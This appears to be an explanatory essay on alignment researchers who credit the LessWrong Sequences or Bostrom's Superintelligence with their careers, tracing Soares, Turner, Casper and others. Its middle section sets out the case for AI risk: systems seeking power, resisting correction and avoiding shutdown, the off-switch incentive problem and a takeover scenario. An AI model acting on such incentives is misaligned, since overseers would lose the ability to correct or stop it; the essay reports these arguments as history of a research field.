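# Alignment researchers who credit the LessWrong Sequences or Bostrom's Superintelligence with their choice of career

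## What are the Sequences and Superintelligence, and what did each ask of its readers?

AI alignment, a part of the wider field of AI safety, is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some alignment researchers have said, in print or in interviews, that reading brought them to the subject, and two texts stand out in their accounts. One is the Sequences, a long series of linked blog posts on reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote mainly between 2006 and 2009. The other is *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how machines might surpass humans and why that could be dangerous. These researchers often also mention LessWrong, the discussion forum that grew out of the Sequences.

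Yudkowsky's Sequences are mostly about how to think and discuss AI along the way, while Bostrom's Superintelligence is about AI from the first chapter.

### The Sequences and LessWrong

Yudkowsky never went to high school or university and taught himself probability theory, statistics and decision theory, as he recounts in the podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*. In 2000 he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to build a safe advanced AI. It later turned to the safety problems that anyone's advanced AI would pose, though Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, could not establish exactly when.

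According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky tried to teach people to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and failed. He then worked directly on AI safety research but made less progress than he wanted. So he wrote the blog posts that became the Sequences to teach the reasoning skills he thought such research needed, hoping to find and train a few new researchers among his readers.

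He published first on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with the economist Robin Hanson as its other main writer. Early in 2009 he used his posts as the initial content for LessWrong, where any registered user could write. By LessWrong's own account, activity there peaked in 2011–13 and hit a low in 2016–17. In 2018 the site's operators rebuilt it and opened the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work.

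Most people now use "the Sequences" to mean a collected edition, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which MIRI's *Rationality* (2015) announced as a six-volume ebook. Its editor, Bensinger (2015), in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, counted 333 essays from the two blogs and five older supplements, sorted into 26 sequences. The collection is about 600,000 words long, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. Before 2015, readers had the original posts, which Bensinger conceded had no standard order and looked more like a looping web than a line. Under his announcement, one commenter remembered an unofficial ebook of every post Yudkowsky wrote from 2006 to 2010, and another admitted to looking up single posts whenever a reference came up. People who say they read the Sequences may therefore have read very different amounts.

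The Sequences contain less about AI than a newcomer might expect. The six volumes cover, in order, Bayesian belief, changing one's mind, minds and goals, science and the physical world, human values, and self-improvement. None of the 26 sequence titles mentions AI. MIRI described the central focus as applying probability theory and the sciences of mind to personal dilemmas and philosophical controversies. The essays on goals and on human values seem to come closest to alignment.

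Yudkowsky asked his readers to adopt a stricter general standard for forming beliefs. It was partly up to them to conclude from there that AI may be dangerous and that they should work on it. A reader could reach that conclusion because of a particular argument about machine goals, because the new habits of reasoning made a strange conclusion harder to dismiss, or because they trusted a writer who had been convincing about everything else. A reader persuaded in any of these ways could later say "the Sequences convinced me".

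### Superintelligence

Bostrom, an academic with a background in philosophy, physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term prospects. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. It has fifteen chapters and 352 pages, which a reader could finish in a week or two.

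Bostrom's *Superintelligence* starts from the idea that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas (publisher's page, 2016 paperback). *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), an academic review, divides the argument that follows into three parts. Bostrom first surveys how a system vastly better than humans in nearly every area might come about. He thinks AI is the likeliest route, ahead of genetic enhancement or brain emulation. He then argues that the default result would probably be catastrophic. Finally, he examines ways of preventing that, many of which, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, turn out to be worse than they look.

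Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* that he expected to have made many mistakes, and he claimed only a fairly sizeable chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century. But he also called steering AI towards safe outcomes the "essential task of our age". Scott Alexander, a blogger and early LessWrong contributor, notes in *Book Review: Human Compatible* that Bostrom ends by saying people need to start working on the control problem (how to keep an AI from acting against its makers' interests) and explaining why this will be very hard. That request is much more direct than anything in the plan of the Sequences, but Brundage found little in the closing chapters on how anyone should act on the concerns raised earlier.

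Alexander treats the book's existence as a sign that the topic deserved books by serious people, even though he thought its contents "unabashedly" weird. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book. Apart from the arguments, its Oxford imprint and famous endorsements may have reassured students who worried that a career in the field would look absurd.

### Three ideas behind the case for AI risk

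Both writers rely on the same three ideas, and neither invented all of them.

**An intelligence explosion.** The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this in the 1960s. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid humans at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Bostrom put the speed of this process as a ratio. If $I$ is a system's intelligence, $O$ the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") and $R$ the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"), then

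$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

While humans do the improving, $O$ depends on how many people work on the system and how good they are. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system does most of the improving itself, so $O$ grows with $I$. If $O$ is proportional to $I$ and $R$ stays constant, growth is exponential. If $R$ rises as fast as $O$, growth is not explosive.

Much of the early disagreement was about those two quantities. Brundage reports that the researcher Katja Grace looked for evidence that more funding for a technology speeds its progress and found surprisingly little. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, suspected that AI might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which would mean that $R$ could rise sharply. Hanson instead thought of intelligence as a bundle of many separate skills, with no single place to improve it, so he could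 not see how one project would race ahead of the rest of the world. These objections, from 2014 and 2015, concern the speed of a takeover more than whether machines could ever surpass people.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence does not settle its final goal. In principle, almost any goal could be paired with almost any degree of intelligence. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. On that definition, a very capable system might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach, and getting smarter would make it better at counting without making it question the goal. The thesis challenges the common hope that a sufficiently clever machine would see for itself what is good. Bostrom allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a mind with an urgent desire to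 be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that such combinations are possible, so the thesis can't be used to predict which goals real systems will have.

The standard illustration is an AI that turns the world into paperclips. Burden presents it as Bostrom's scenario, in which a system given the trivial goal of making paperclips converts the Earth into a factory. Yudkowsky told Harris that, as far as he knew, he had said "paperclips" first, on a mailing list, though he allowed that Bostrom might have. He also drew a different lesson from the scenario. In MIRI's transcript, he says nobody at a serious laboratory would be dumb enough to ask for paperclips. He worries instead that getting an AI to hold any particular goal is technically difficult, so it may end up with a worthless goal that nobody chose.

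**Most goals give a system reason to gain power and avoid shutdown.** Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Staying in operation, keeping its goal unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources all help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. Even without a survival instinct, a system has a reason to keep running if it can do more towards its goal by running tomorrow than by being off. Bostrom credits the researcher Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the idea in 2008.

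An off switch does not obviously help. Burden summarises work by Nate Soares and colleagues on an AI that assigns a numerical value to each outcome and has a shutdown button. If the designers make shutdown worth less to the AI than carrying on, it has a reason to stop people pressing the button. If they make shutdown worth more, it has a reason to behave so badly that people press it. If they make the two equal, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

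Together, these ideas form the argument that a university seminar outline, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, reconstructs from the book. An intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, and it would leave one system able to control any resource on Earth, including humans. That system's goals need not match ours, and most goals would give it reasons to take resources and resist correction. Catastrophe is therefore a plausible default. Each step is open to dispute. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, tested the theory behind the two claims about the system's goals against four lines of objection, including moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) and the untidiness of human motives.

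Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments overlap, which makes it harder to credit either writer alone. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky in the 2012 paper and, in the book, borrows his point that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. A researcher who names *Superintelligence* may have been persuaded by an argument that LessWrong readers already knew.

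### A small field

Someone convinced by these arguments in 2010 had few places to work on the problem. Burden's history of the years before 2014 centres on two research organisations, the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and describes the work as largely theoretical. There was also little else to read. Brundage lists conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books as the main literature before *Superintelligence*, which he judged clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of them.

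A visiting fellowship at the Singularity Institute was one way into the field. The institute's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* set out three basic requirements: the ability to get things done, a serious aspiration to rationality, and a passion for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). Readers of the Sequences had already been practising rationality over hundreds of posts. The call did not list a computer science degree as a basic requirement, and the institute urged people to apply even if they doubted they were good enough, because capable candidates had held back for that reason before.

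Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had taken off in 2012, before *Superintelligence* appeared. Burden credits the attention that both the book and the new technology attracted with drawing talent and money into the field, and does not try to separate their effects. Brundage notes that Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre under Bostrom. Someone who read the book in 2015 could also see AI systems improving and grants appearing.

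### What a testimony can claim for a text

When a researcher writes that a text "got me into alignment", the phrase can cover three separate claims.

The weakest kind of credit is first exposure, where the person first heard of the ideas from the text. Even this is easy to get slightly wrong. Yudkowsky also wrote a popular serial, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, whose chapters pointed readers to LessWrong. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had discovered the site through the serial, so some of them may have read it before the Sequences.

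To say that a text persuaded someone is to say that they did not think AI risk was real or important before reading it, and did afterwards. They may already have known the ideas for years and thought them silly, and a reader who first met the ideas in the text may not have been persuaded by it.

The strongest claim is that the text led the person to take a different degree, job or research topic. Plenty of people could accept Bostrom's argument and carry on as physicists, and for those who did move, a fellowship or a grant may have mattered as much as the reading. A text can also prompt a change of work without changing the reader's beliefs about AI. Suppose the Sequences convinced a programmer in 2010, but she kept her job because the subject seemed disreputable. *Superintelligence* could then have prompted her to move in 2015 by giving her a book from Oxford University Press to show her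 family.

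## How did the Sequences and LessWrong bring researchers into alignment, by their own account?

Nate Soares says he first encountered the idea of AI risk in the Sequences, was persuaded by them, and gave up another plan for his life as a result. He described this in January 2014 in *On saving the world* (Soares, 2014), about a year after reading the posts. His account is much more detailed than those that follow, and it shows how many steps there can be between finding a website and changing careers.

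### The plan Soares gave up

Soares grew up in a village of about 1,200 people and did well at school without much effort. At fourteen, long before he turned to AI, he learned how the United States government works and was shocked. He had assumed that clever people had designed the system carefully and were still maintaining it. Instead he saw loopholes, and adults who argued over who should hold power without asking whether to change the system itself. He decided to try to save the world. He didn't expect to succeed, but he reasoned that if everyone who got that far gave up because the odds were bad, the rare person who could succeed would never try.

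In 2005 a teacher introduced him to the novel *Ishmael*, and he widened his aim from repairing governments to working out an ideal society, or at least a system that would keep improving itself. He had been ahead of his class in maths but chose not to pursue it, because he thought this project would require charisma, political connections and an understanding of how governments work. He went to college in Washington, D.C., to study political science, then switched to economics and also took computer science as a fallback. After three attempts at startups, he became a software engineer at Google and worked on his plans in the evenings.

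By then he had two projects, a book of cheap reforms with potentially large benefits and a website, simplifience, meant to put its readers in a more rational frame of mind. He had found that when he explained his ideas, hardly anyone attacked the logic, but people got stuck three or four steps before the interesting part. He calls this an inferential gap, a LessWrong term for the difference between what a speaker and a listener take as known. He thought he would have to change how people reasoned before he could win them over to his politics. Yudkowsky had reached much the same conclusion about AI safety when he set out to write the Sequences.

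### How he came to take AI risk seriously

Soares found the Sequences by accident. While doing research for simplifience, he kept landing on LessWrong articles that said what he was trying to say better than he could. At first he read only the posts about ideas he already had, and it took him what he calls an embarrassingly long time to see that the rest might teach him something. He then read on to improve his thinking. It did not occur to him that the author might have a cause of his own, let alone one more pressing than Soares's.

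Soares paid attention to the case for AI risk because of the way Yudkowsky argued, "above all else". He recognised from his own experience the long, careful explanations, the detours through subjects that looked irrelevant, and the readers who dropped out to debate something two or three steps before the point. This is odd evidence, since a writer with a false conclusion could argue in exactly the same way, but it gave Soares a reason to keep reading when he might otherwise have dismissed the conclusion as silly.

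After that he accepted the argument quickly, because he already held most of its premises. He thought society was bad at coordinating, so he didn't trust that someone else was dealing with the problem. He had long believed that little can hold back a strong intelligence. He had vaguely hoped that an AI would seek out good values, an idea Bostrom's orthogonality thesis challenges, but he was a moral relativist and gave it up easily. The stakes were as high as they could be. A reader who trusted institutions, or who believed that a clever machine would discover objective moral facts, could have read the same posts and rejected one of these steps.

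Soares says he was frightened by what he had overlooked, not by the intelligence explosion itself. In nearly ten years he had never asked whether designing better social systems was the best thing he could do for the world, and he had never thought about existential risk. If he had missed something that large, he could not trust the reasoning that had led him to his project, so he dropped the project and started again from the beginning. He did not conclude that his political ideas were wrong. In 2014 he still thought some of them were important, and it still hurt that something else had outranked them.

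### Checking the conclusion

He took many months to move from one cause to the other. He had devoted himself to the first big problem he met, and he saw that taking up the second just because it was bigger would repeat the mistake. He also knew that he was biased towards Yudkowsky's view, because Yudkowsky had introduced him to the subject. So he made a list of errors to watch for. One was the conjunction fallacy, which makes a detailed story feel more likely than a bare one, although each added detail makes it less likely. Another was Pascal's mugging, where enormous stakes make an argument persuasive even though its probability is tiny. A third was relying too heavily on the inside view, which is one's own model of a case, rather than on how similar cases have turned out. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI's conclusions.

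This is a more serious check than most people make before changing their minds, and it counts in favour of the account, though it is hard to say how much. Soares writes that he read a lot and weighed the evidence, but he does not say what he read or which objections came closest to succeeding. He also tested Yudkowsky's conclusion partly with ideas Yudkowsky had himself written about, the conjunction fallacy and Pascal's mugging.

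One part of Soares's story left a public record. He was writing the site simplifience while he discovered the Sequences, and he told his readers that they could see its articles become more and more like the Sequences.

Soares insists that his drive did not come from the Sequences, writing that the passion had always been there and was "merely redirected". Many years later, he described a similar childhood to Raskin in *Interview with Nate Soares*. He remembered reading *Ender's Game* at about eleven, while sitting through the same biology lessons again, and liking the story of a boy who is taken to a space station to save the planet. By the time he found the Sequences, he had been looking for the world's biggest problem for nine years and was willing to rearrange his life around it.

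Other readers of the site were different. A commenter on another of Soares's posts, *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (Soares, 2014), described reading about peak oil and climate change at fourteen and concluding that one person could do nothing about them. The commenter chose nursing, partly because it would be useful in any future. After spending time on LessWrong, the commenter also felt that one *ought* to want to save the world, but still believed it was impossible.

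### From agreement to a job at MIRI

Soares agreed with MIRI but was afraid that, after all those years, the most he could do was earn money and give it away. He had taken two maths classes at college outside the computer science department, and although he had read about maths for pleasure, he had never formally studied the logic that MIRI's research used.

In August 2013 he began donating to MIRI and teaching himself. By his own estimate, he put in slightly under 500 hours from 11 August to 12 December, usually 30 to 40 a week, while keeping his job at Google. He worked through seven textbooks, finishing five, and summarised two of MIRI's research papers. He reports that his performance at work fell from "exemplary" to "good" and that he twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep. He posted reviews of the books as he finished them, and he says he managed to signal his competence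 and drive to the right people.

MIRI then invited Soares to the first two days of its December workshop on logic, probability and reflection, with the option of staying longer if things went well. They did, and he helped the researcher Benya Fallenstein find a result about "tiling agents", a problem in mathematical logic about AI systems that build successors like themselves. Soon afterwards MIRI asked him to become a research associate. The role was unpaid, so he stayed at Google and kept donating. He became a full-time researcher at MIRI on 1 April 2014 and its executive director on 1 June 2015. In an update about a year after the original post, he counted twelve papers, and he was the main author of nine.

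Soares gives two reasons why the change went faster than his earlier efforts. MIRI had already spent years explaining the problem and finding people who could work on it, which felt to him like skipping ahead ten years. His own task had also become much simpler, because he now had to get good at logic and decision theory by reading maths books instead of trying to convince the entire world of some strange, unpolished ideas. Yudkowsky's posts made him want to help, but MIRI gave him a reading list, a workshop to aim for and, eventually, a salary.

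### Kumar and Shovelain

The stories of Ramana Kumar and Justin Shovelain come from an interviewer who asked AI safety researchers how they had entered the field and wrote up each answer in a paragraph. The wording is the interviewer's, so a phrase such as "introduced him to" may be more or less exact than what the researcher said.

Kumar began reading in 2008. The interviewer says he read LessWrong as it was getting started, but the forum only opened in 2009, so he probably read the posts on Overcoming Bias. They introduced him to existential risk and AI alignment. He must have become convinced at some point, since he later looked for ways into alignment research, but the profile does not say what convinced him or when.

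In the meantime Kumar was doing a PhD in computer science on theorem proving and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The work had some links to AI research but was not part of it. While exploring routes into alignment, he applied to a MIRI workshop. He made many contacts there, and research collaborations followed. One, with Fallenstein, who had also worked with Soares, won a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on existential risks. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was setting up a safety team around this time and already had Kumar in mind as a possible hire. He joined in the second round of hiring.

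Reading the Sequences was only one of the steps that led him to safety work at DeepMind. The Sequences got him interested in a workshop at MIRI, though he might have come to it by another route. He found his collaborators through the workshop, and they helped him win a grant. By the time DeepMind was hiring, he had alignment research to show as well as a doctorate.

In about 2003, before the Sequences were written, Shovelain was following SL4, a mailing list on transhumanism (using technology to go beyond human limits), AI safety and existential risk. Yudkowsky was one of several writers there. At university Shovelain chose courses in computer science, mathematics and physics by how useful he thought they would be for reducing existential risk. He started a PhD, got in touch with the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and joined its fellows programme. He left the PhD and has worked on AI safety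 and existential risk ever since, first on technical questions and later on strategy at Convergence, a research organisation he co-founded.

Of the five researchers whose routes can be traced step by step, Shovelain is the only one whose reading seems to have shaped what he studied at university. His account is strong evidence of Yudkowsky's influence but weak evidence for the Sequences, which did not exist yet. It is also evidence that a mailing list with many contributors influenced him, and it gives no way to separate Yudkowsky's influence from theirs.

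### Reading as one influence among several

According to the same interviewer, William Saunders read a lot of early rationalist and effective altruist material while studying computer science at college. ("Rationalist" is the usual name for the community that formed around LessWrong.) He next did a master's degree that had little to do with AI safety but taught him some machine learning, and spent a year and a half at Google improving those skills. He then began working directly on safety, through MIRI's summer fellows programme and an internship at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He started a PhD in machine learning but left it to work at Ought, a research organisation, on methods for supervising AI systems that are hard to check directly. He later joined OpenAI's alignment team.

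At most, the profile supports the claim that this reading was his first exposure to the subject. It does not say that the reading persuaded him, or that he went to Google with safety in mind. The facts fit a long preparation that began with the Sequences, but they also fit a programmer who had read some interesting posts and came back to them when he had the skills to act on them.

John Wentworth also knew about AI safety and the rationalists at college, but neither was his main focus. During five years as a data scientist, he became fascinated by agency, or what it means for something to have goals and act on them, though he was not thinking about AI in particular. Around the time he left his job, MIRI researchers published *Embedded Agency*, a series of LessWrong posts about agents that are part of the world they reason about. It looked strikingly like some of what he had been working on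 alone.

The interviewer implies that Wentworth left his job, went to MIRI's summer fellowship and won his first grant all in 2018, which would make him a funded alignment researcher within months of seeing the posts. Wentworth (2021) gives more precise dates in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He writes that he left in late 2018, tried a few different things over the following year, and got the grant in late 2019, which would put the summer fellowship in 2019 as well. He thinks that someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted to do would need only a few months rather than a year.

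Wentworth mostly credits LessWrong as it was in 2018 and after. He wrote a fair bit on the forum and worked on some problems about agency before he left his job, and he recommends this way of easing into the field. He does not quite call the Sequences required reading, but he warns that people who skip them risk mistakes that will be obvious to those who have read them, and that many colleagues will be somewhat surprised to meet an alignment researcher who has not. A commenter under the same post, a 50-year-old independent alignment researcher, had never read them and did not plan to, but recommended one piece that Yudkowsky had worked on, about AI systems that accept correction.

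A doctoral student in physics writes on his website that he read *Superintelligence* in 2016 as an undergraduate and thought it brilliant, but assumed that a theoretical physicist could not work on AI risk. Three years later, near the end of his first year of graduate school, he started reading LessWrong and read all of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the book version of the Sequences. He then decided that mathematical physics was not for him and moved to an adviser who was taking up machine learning, though he does not quite say that the reading caused the decision. AI safety became his main interest about two years after that, once he had read another book on alignment, and he was still looking for a project when he wrote the page.

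Buck Shlegeris left a technology company to join MIRI. Answering readers' questions in 2019, he said that he had joined without a strong model of his own of why MIRI's work made sense. Soares had deeply impressed him with his thoughts on computer science and physics, and Yudkowsky seemed very smart from his writing. Soares, who did much of the persuading, had himself been recruited through the Sequences.

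Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* may be the best way to make someone want to read the Sequences, which look opaque at first.

### LessWrong as a place to get noticed

LessWrong also gave researchers who were already convinced a place to show their work, which a book could not do. Soares posted his reviews there in 2013, and by the time Wentworth was advising newcomers, posting had become a normal way to apply for funding.

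The Long-Term Future Fund paid for Wentworth's research, and in 2021 he considered it the best source of money for independent alignment work. Summarising one of the fund's managers, he says that a successful applicant usually needed one of three things: an application that itself showed a clear understanding of the alignment problem and an honest research strategy, which few did; a recommendation from someone the managers knew and trusted; or public writing that showed the same understanding, mainly LessWrong posts and comments. He expected most newcomers to depend on the third. He added that writing enough would also make the first two easier, because newcomers would get better at explaining themselves and would get to know people.

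The process could be slow. One commenter under Wentworth's post took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019, alongside a full-time job and children, hoping at first just to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He blogged about some ideas that turned out to be bad, then about better ones for roughly a year, and applied to the fund. It turned him down, but his application was passed around, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant.

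Researchers who say LessWrong brought them into the field may mean that they found the arguments there, or that they were already persuaded and found readers, critics and a funder there. Soares could truthfully say both, while Wentworth's account supports the second much better than the first.

### The years between reading and working

Soares took about fifteen months from reading the Sequences to a paid job. He was unusually quick.

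| Researcher | First relevant reading | First alignment post or funding mentioned | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | around January 2013 | MIRI researcher, April 2014 | about 15 months |
| Kumar | 2008 | grant from the Future of Life Institute, 2015 at the earliest | seven years or more |
| Shovelain | around 2003 | Singularity Institute fellowship, after starting a PhD | probably four years or more |
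| Saunders | at college | MIRI summer fellowship, after a master's and 18 months at Google | probably three years or more |
| Wentworth | at college, by about 2013 | Long-Term Future Fund grant, late 2019 | six years or more |

The figures for Shovelain and Saunders assume that their degrees took the usual time. Kumar's figure depends on when the institute began paying out its grants. Soares referred to the grants as still to come when he answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015.

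Much else can happen over gaps this long. Saunders and Wentworth learned technical skills they would have wanted in any career, and Kumar finished much of a doctorate. The field also changed. Kumar could not have joined a safety team at DeepMind in 2008, because the company did not exist yet. Even if the Sequences had fully convinced him that year, he would have had to wait, study or work for very little money.

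All five also attended a workshop, fellowship or summer school run by MIRI or its predecessor. This is roughly what Yudkowsky had hoped the posts would lead to, but it makes the influence of the Sequences hard to separate from that of the institute. People who had read Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, were the most likely to apply, and those who got in met researchers who could teach them and work with them.

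MIRI was actively looking for such people. In the same question session, Soares said that it was short of talent more than money, with three researchers and a fourth due in August. It planned four or five more workshops that summer, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organisation that teaches reasoning skills, was to run a summer fellows programme in July. He said MIRI judged its success partly by how many people had attended a workshop. One questioner assumed that LessWrong and the Harry Potter serial had been a significant source of recruits, probably including Soares. Another, who like Soares had planned to change the world through politics or economics before deciding that existential risk mattered more, asked what the change had been like for him.

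By 2021 Wentworth thought that the delay itself had become useful. Alignment had mostly recruited undergraduates, who had no other career to give up and would work for very little, but had not had time to build the broad technical knowledge that the research needed. The Sequences were now more than ten years old, and he supposed there must be postgraduates and adjunct professors who had read them when young, roughly understood the alignment problem, and had since become good at something technical. He thought they could probably earn more as independent alignment researchers than at their universities, and he urged them to write up their ideas on LessWrong and apply for a grant.

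## How did Superintelligence bring researchers into alignment, by their own account?

Alex Turner had already read the Sequences and thought alignment was a serious problem when he started *Superintelligence*, but he says he saw it as "basically The Problem" only after finishing the book. He describes this change of view, under the username TurnTrout, in *Interpersonal Approaches for X-Risk Education*, a LessWrong post asking how best to interest friends in alignment. When he read the book, he was in the second year of a doctorate in AI, working on something unrelated. Within months he had changed both his topic and his supervisor. Stephen Casper and Scott Emmons also named the book to the interviewer who profiled Kumar and Saunders.

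### What Turner got from the book

Turner had already read about alignment before he read the book. About a year before he wrote the post, he had come across *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which led him to the Sequences and then to more reading on alignment. In the comments under *Interpersonal Approaches for X-Risk Education*, he lists what he had read before Bostrom: Yudkowsky's proposal for what an AI should value, the blog Wait But Why, an introduction to the intelligence explosion, and LessWrong posts about malevolent genies. So he probably knew most of the main arguments already, but they had not led him to think "I, personally, want and need to take serious action on this".

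Turner says much of the book's value came from making him think seriously about the problem for an extended period. He doesn't mention any argument of Bostrom's that was new to him. If he is right, the book's length mattered at least as much as its contents, and another long, careful book on the subject might have had the same effect.

He also doubted that the book would have worked on its own. If someone had given it to him a year earlier, he thought, he would have fixated on the words he didn't know. One commenter preferred to say that he worked on alignment and send people to *Superintelligence* if they pressed him for details, because the Harry Potter serial put many people off. Another wanted newcomers to start with the serial and the Sequences, since he cared more about how they reasoned than about whether they had heard of the problem. Turner found it hard to imagine anyone reaching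 his own state of mind from Bostrom's book alone, though he admitted he might be generalising too much from his own case.

Ondrej Bajgar, whom the same interviewer profiled, came to AI through a shorter text. He read Wait But Why's article on AI while studying maths and became convinced that AI would be enormously important. He began studying machine learning, without any particular focus on safety, and got a job at IBM. He gradually came to worry about AI's long-term effects later, at the big AI conferences he attended for work.

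### When did he read it?

The interviewer says Turner read *Superintelligence* in 2017. Turner's own website says he became convinced in early 2018 that someone needed to solve the alignment problem. He ties this conviction to getting through the book, so the two dates fit if he read it late in 2017 and finished around the new year.

His other posts suggest the same. In *Swimming Upstream*, Turner (2018) describes himself in January as having come to terms with the problem "mere weeks before". He also puts the book last in a year of reading. He wrote that in the second year of his doctorate, which he had started in autumn 2016, so he wrote it no earlier than autumn 2017. The posts don't give an exact month, but a conviction that formed in December or early January would fit both dates.

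According to the interviewer's profile, Turner read the Harry Potter serial in 2016, during college. That date is harder to reconcile with his account, because a year before the second year of his doctorate would be autumn 2016 at the earliest, when he was already a graduate student. Either Turner rounded the gap down to a year or the profile is off by a few months.

The profile also misleads about the order of events, which matters more. It says that Turner studied a lot of maths, got to know safety researchers, and then applied for an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). But according to *Swimming Upstream*, he found the internship in January, before he had read any results in AI safety, and did much of his preparation while applying or afterwards.

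### From the book to a new supervisor

Turner was an AI student, but he says he didn't remember much formal maths or computer science. His university taught nothing on AI safety, and both of the AI-minded professors he spoke to dismissed alignment work, he wrote in an early LessWrong comment. He planned to spend his free time going through MIRI's research guide, a reading list of textbooks. He believed then that he would have to study for years before he was worthy of contributing.

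His first textbook was on set theory. He finished it in just over a week alongside a heavy course load, and spent three hours stuck on one proof. He posted a review, as Soares had done with his own textbooks in 2013. By the time he wrote about his change of career, he had reviewed four more textbooks, on AI, linear algebra, statistics and analysis.

CHAI wanted applicants with a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. Turner was very sceptical of his chances that year, but he thought applying would at least show him what to work on. He opened *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on open research problems, and started on the one that interested him most. After about twenty minutes, he had an idea. He assumed somebody had already had it or that it was obviously flawed, so he tried hard to find a flaw in it, then coded some experiments. The results supported the idea, and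 it became his proposal.

Turner was still not planning to change his doctorate. The change began with a conversation in a car with Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, whose workshop he was attending. When he told her about his preparations for technical safety work, she asked why, in that case, he was working on molecules. Turner writes that this question changed the trajectory of his professional life. It took him a week to sit down and think about it properly.

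His supervisor disagreed with him about the importance of preparing safety measures for more advanced systems, and he doubted he would get support for a change of topic. If he left the laboratory, he would lose a paid position with no promise of funding after the summer, and he might have to drop out or borrow heavily. Then CHAI accepted him, and he asked for advice from friends at the Center for Applied Rationality, his university's confidential services and a mailing list of workshop alumni, where safety researchers at several organisations replied. He also imagined that a year had passed and the switch had gone terribly, and tried to work out why.

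He eventually found a new supervisor and arranged an internship at CHAI for the summer of 2018. At the end of his doctorate in 2022, he recalled thinking that he would rather be expelled than miss it.

Turner's account of the switch in *Swimming Upstream* does not mention *Superintelligence*. He credits deliberately applying the Sequences with nearly every change he made in those months, and he insists that he had the particular essays in mind at the time. The two posts can both be right. *Superintelligence* seems to explain why he wanted to work on alignment, while the Sequences helped him disagree with his supervisor and risk his funding. But someone who had read only *Swimming Upstream* would conclude that Yudkowsky's writing brought him into the field.

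Turner also researched at least one idea from Bostrom's book, instrumental convergence, which he set out to prove mathematically in 2019. He defined a system's power in a given situation as, roughly, its average ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there. He and his colleagues then showed that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open, and in that sense seeking power, is optimal for most goals a system could be given. A leading machine learning conference selected their paper for a spotlight talk in 2021.

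Turner has since come to disagree with some of this work. By October 2024 he thought the papers had wrongly treated the reward used to train a system as the system's own goal, and he sometimes fantasised about retracting one of them. He had also come to see serious problems in what he calls the "classical" arguments for alignment. He stayed in the field despite his doubts about the case that drew him in.

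### Casper's change of subject

In 2026, Stephen Casper told Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, that he had read *Superintelligence* in 2018 and become fairly convinced that he could do more good in AI than in biotechnology. He says he "pretty quickly" dropped his plans and devoted himself to AI safety that same year, starting with problems in alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). He had told the earlier interviewer much the same, saying that the book caused him to switch from biology and bioinformatics to statistics and machine learning.

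*Stephen M. Casper* (Abugov and Shang, 2020), a student newspaper profile written while Casper was a Harvard undergraduate, provides some independent evidence for the dates. According to the profile, he worked on a bioinformatics project in the summer of 2018. By December 2020 he was studying statistics, writing a thesis on a type of threat to AI systems that learn by trial and error, and planning a career in machine learning. He had been writing papers and blog posts on deep learning for the past few years.

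This is better evidence of when he moved than most of what the other researchers can offer, because nobody was trying to explain how he got into AI, but it doesn't show why he moved. Abugov and Shang don't mention Bostrom, and they give much more space to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Casper sat on the board of Harvard's effective altruism club and founded a fellowship programme that more than 25 other university groups had since adopted.

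Casper had been interested in the movement since high school, which probably made it easier for *Superintelligence* to persuade him to change career. He was already asking which career would do the most good, so Bostrom only had to convince him of a different answer. Someone who chose bioinformatics out of love for the subject could agree with the whole book and still stay in the field. Casper was also an undergraduate with at least two years left, and he gave up far less by changing subject than Turner did.

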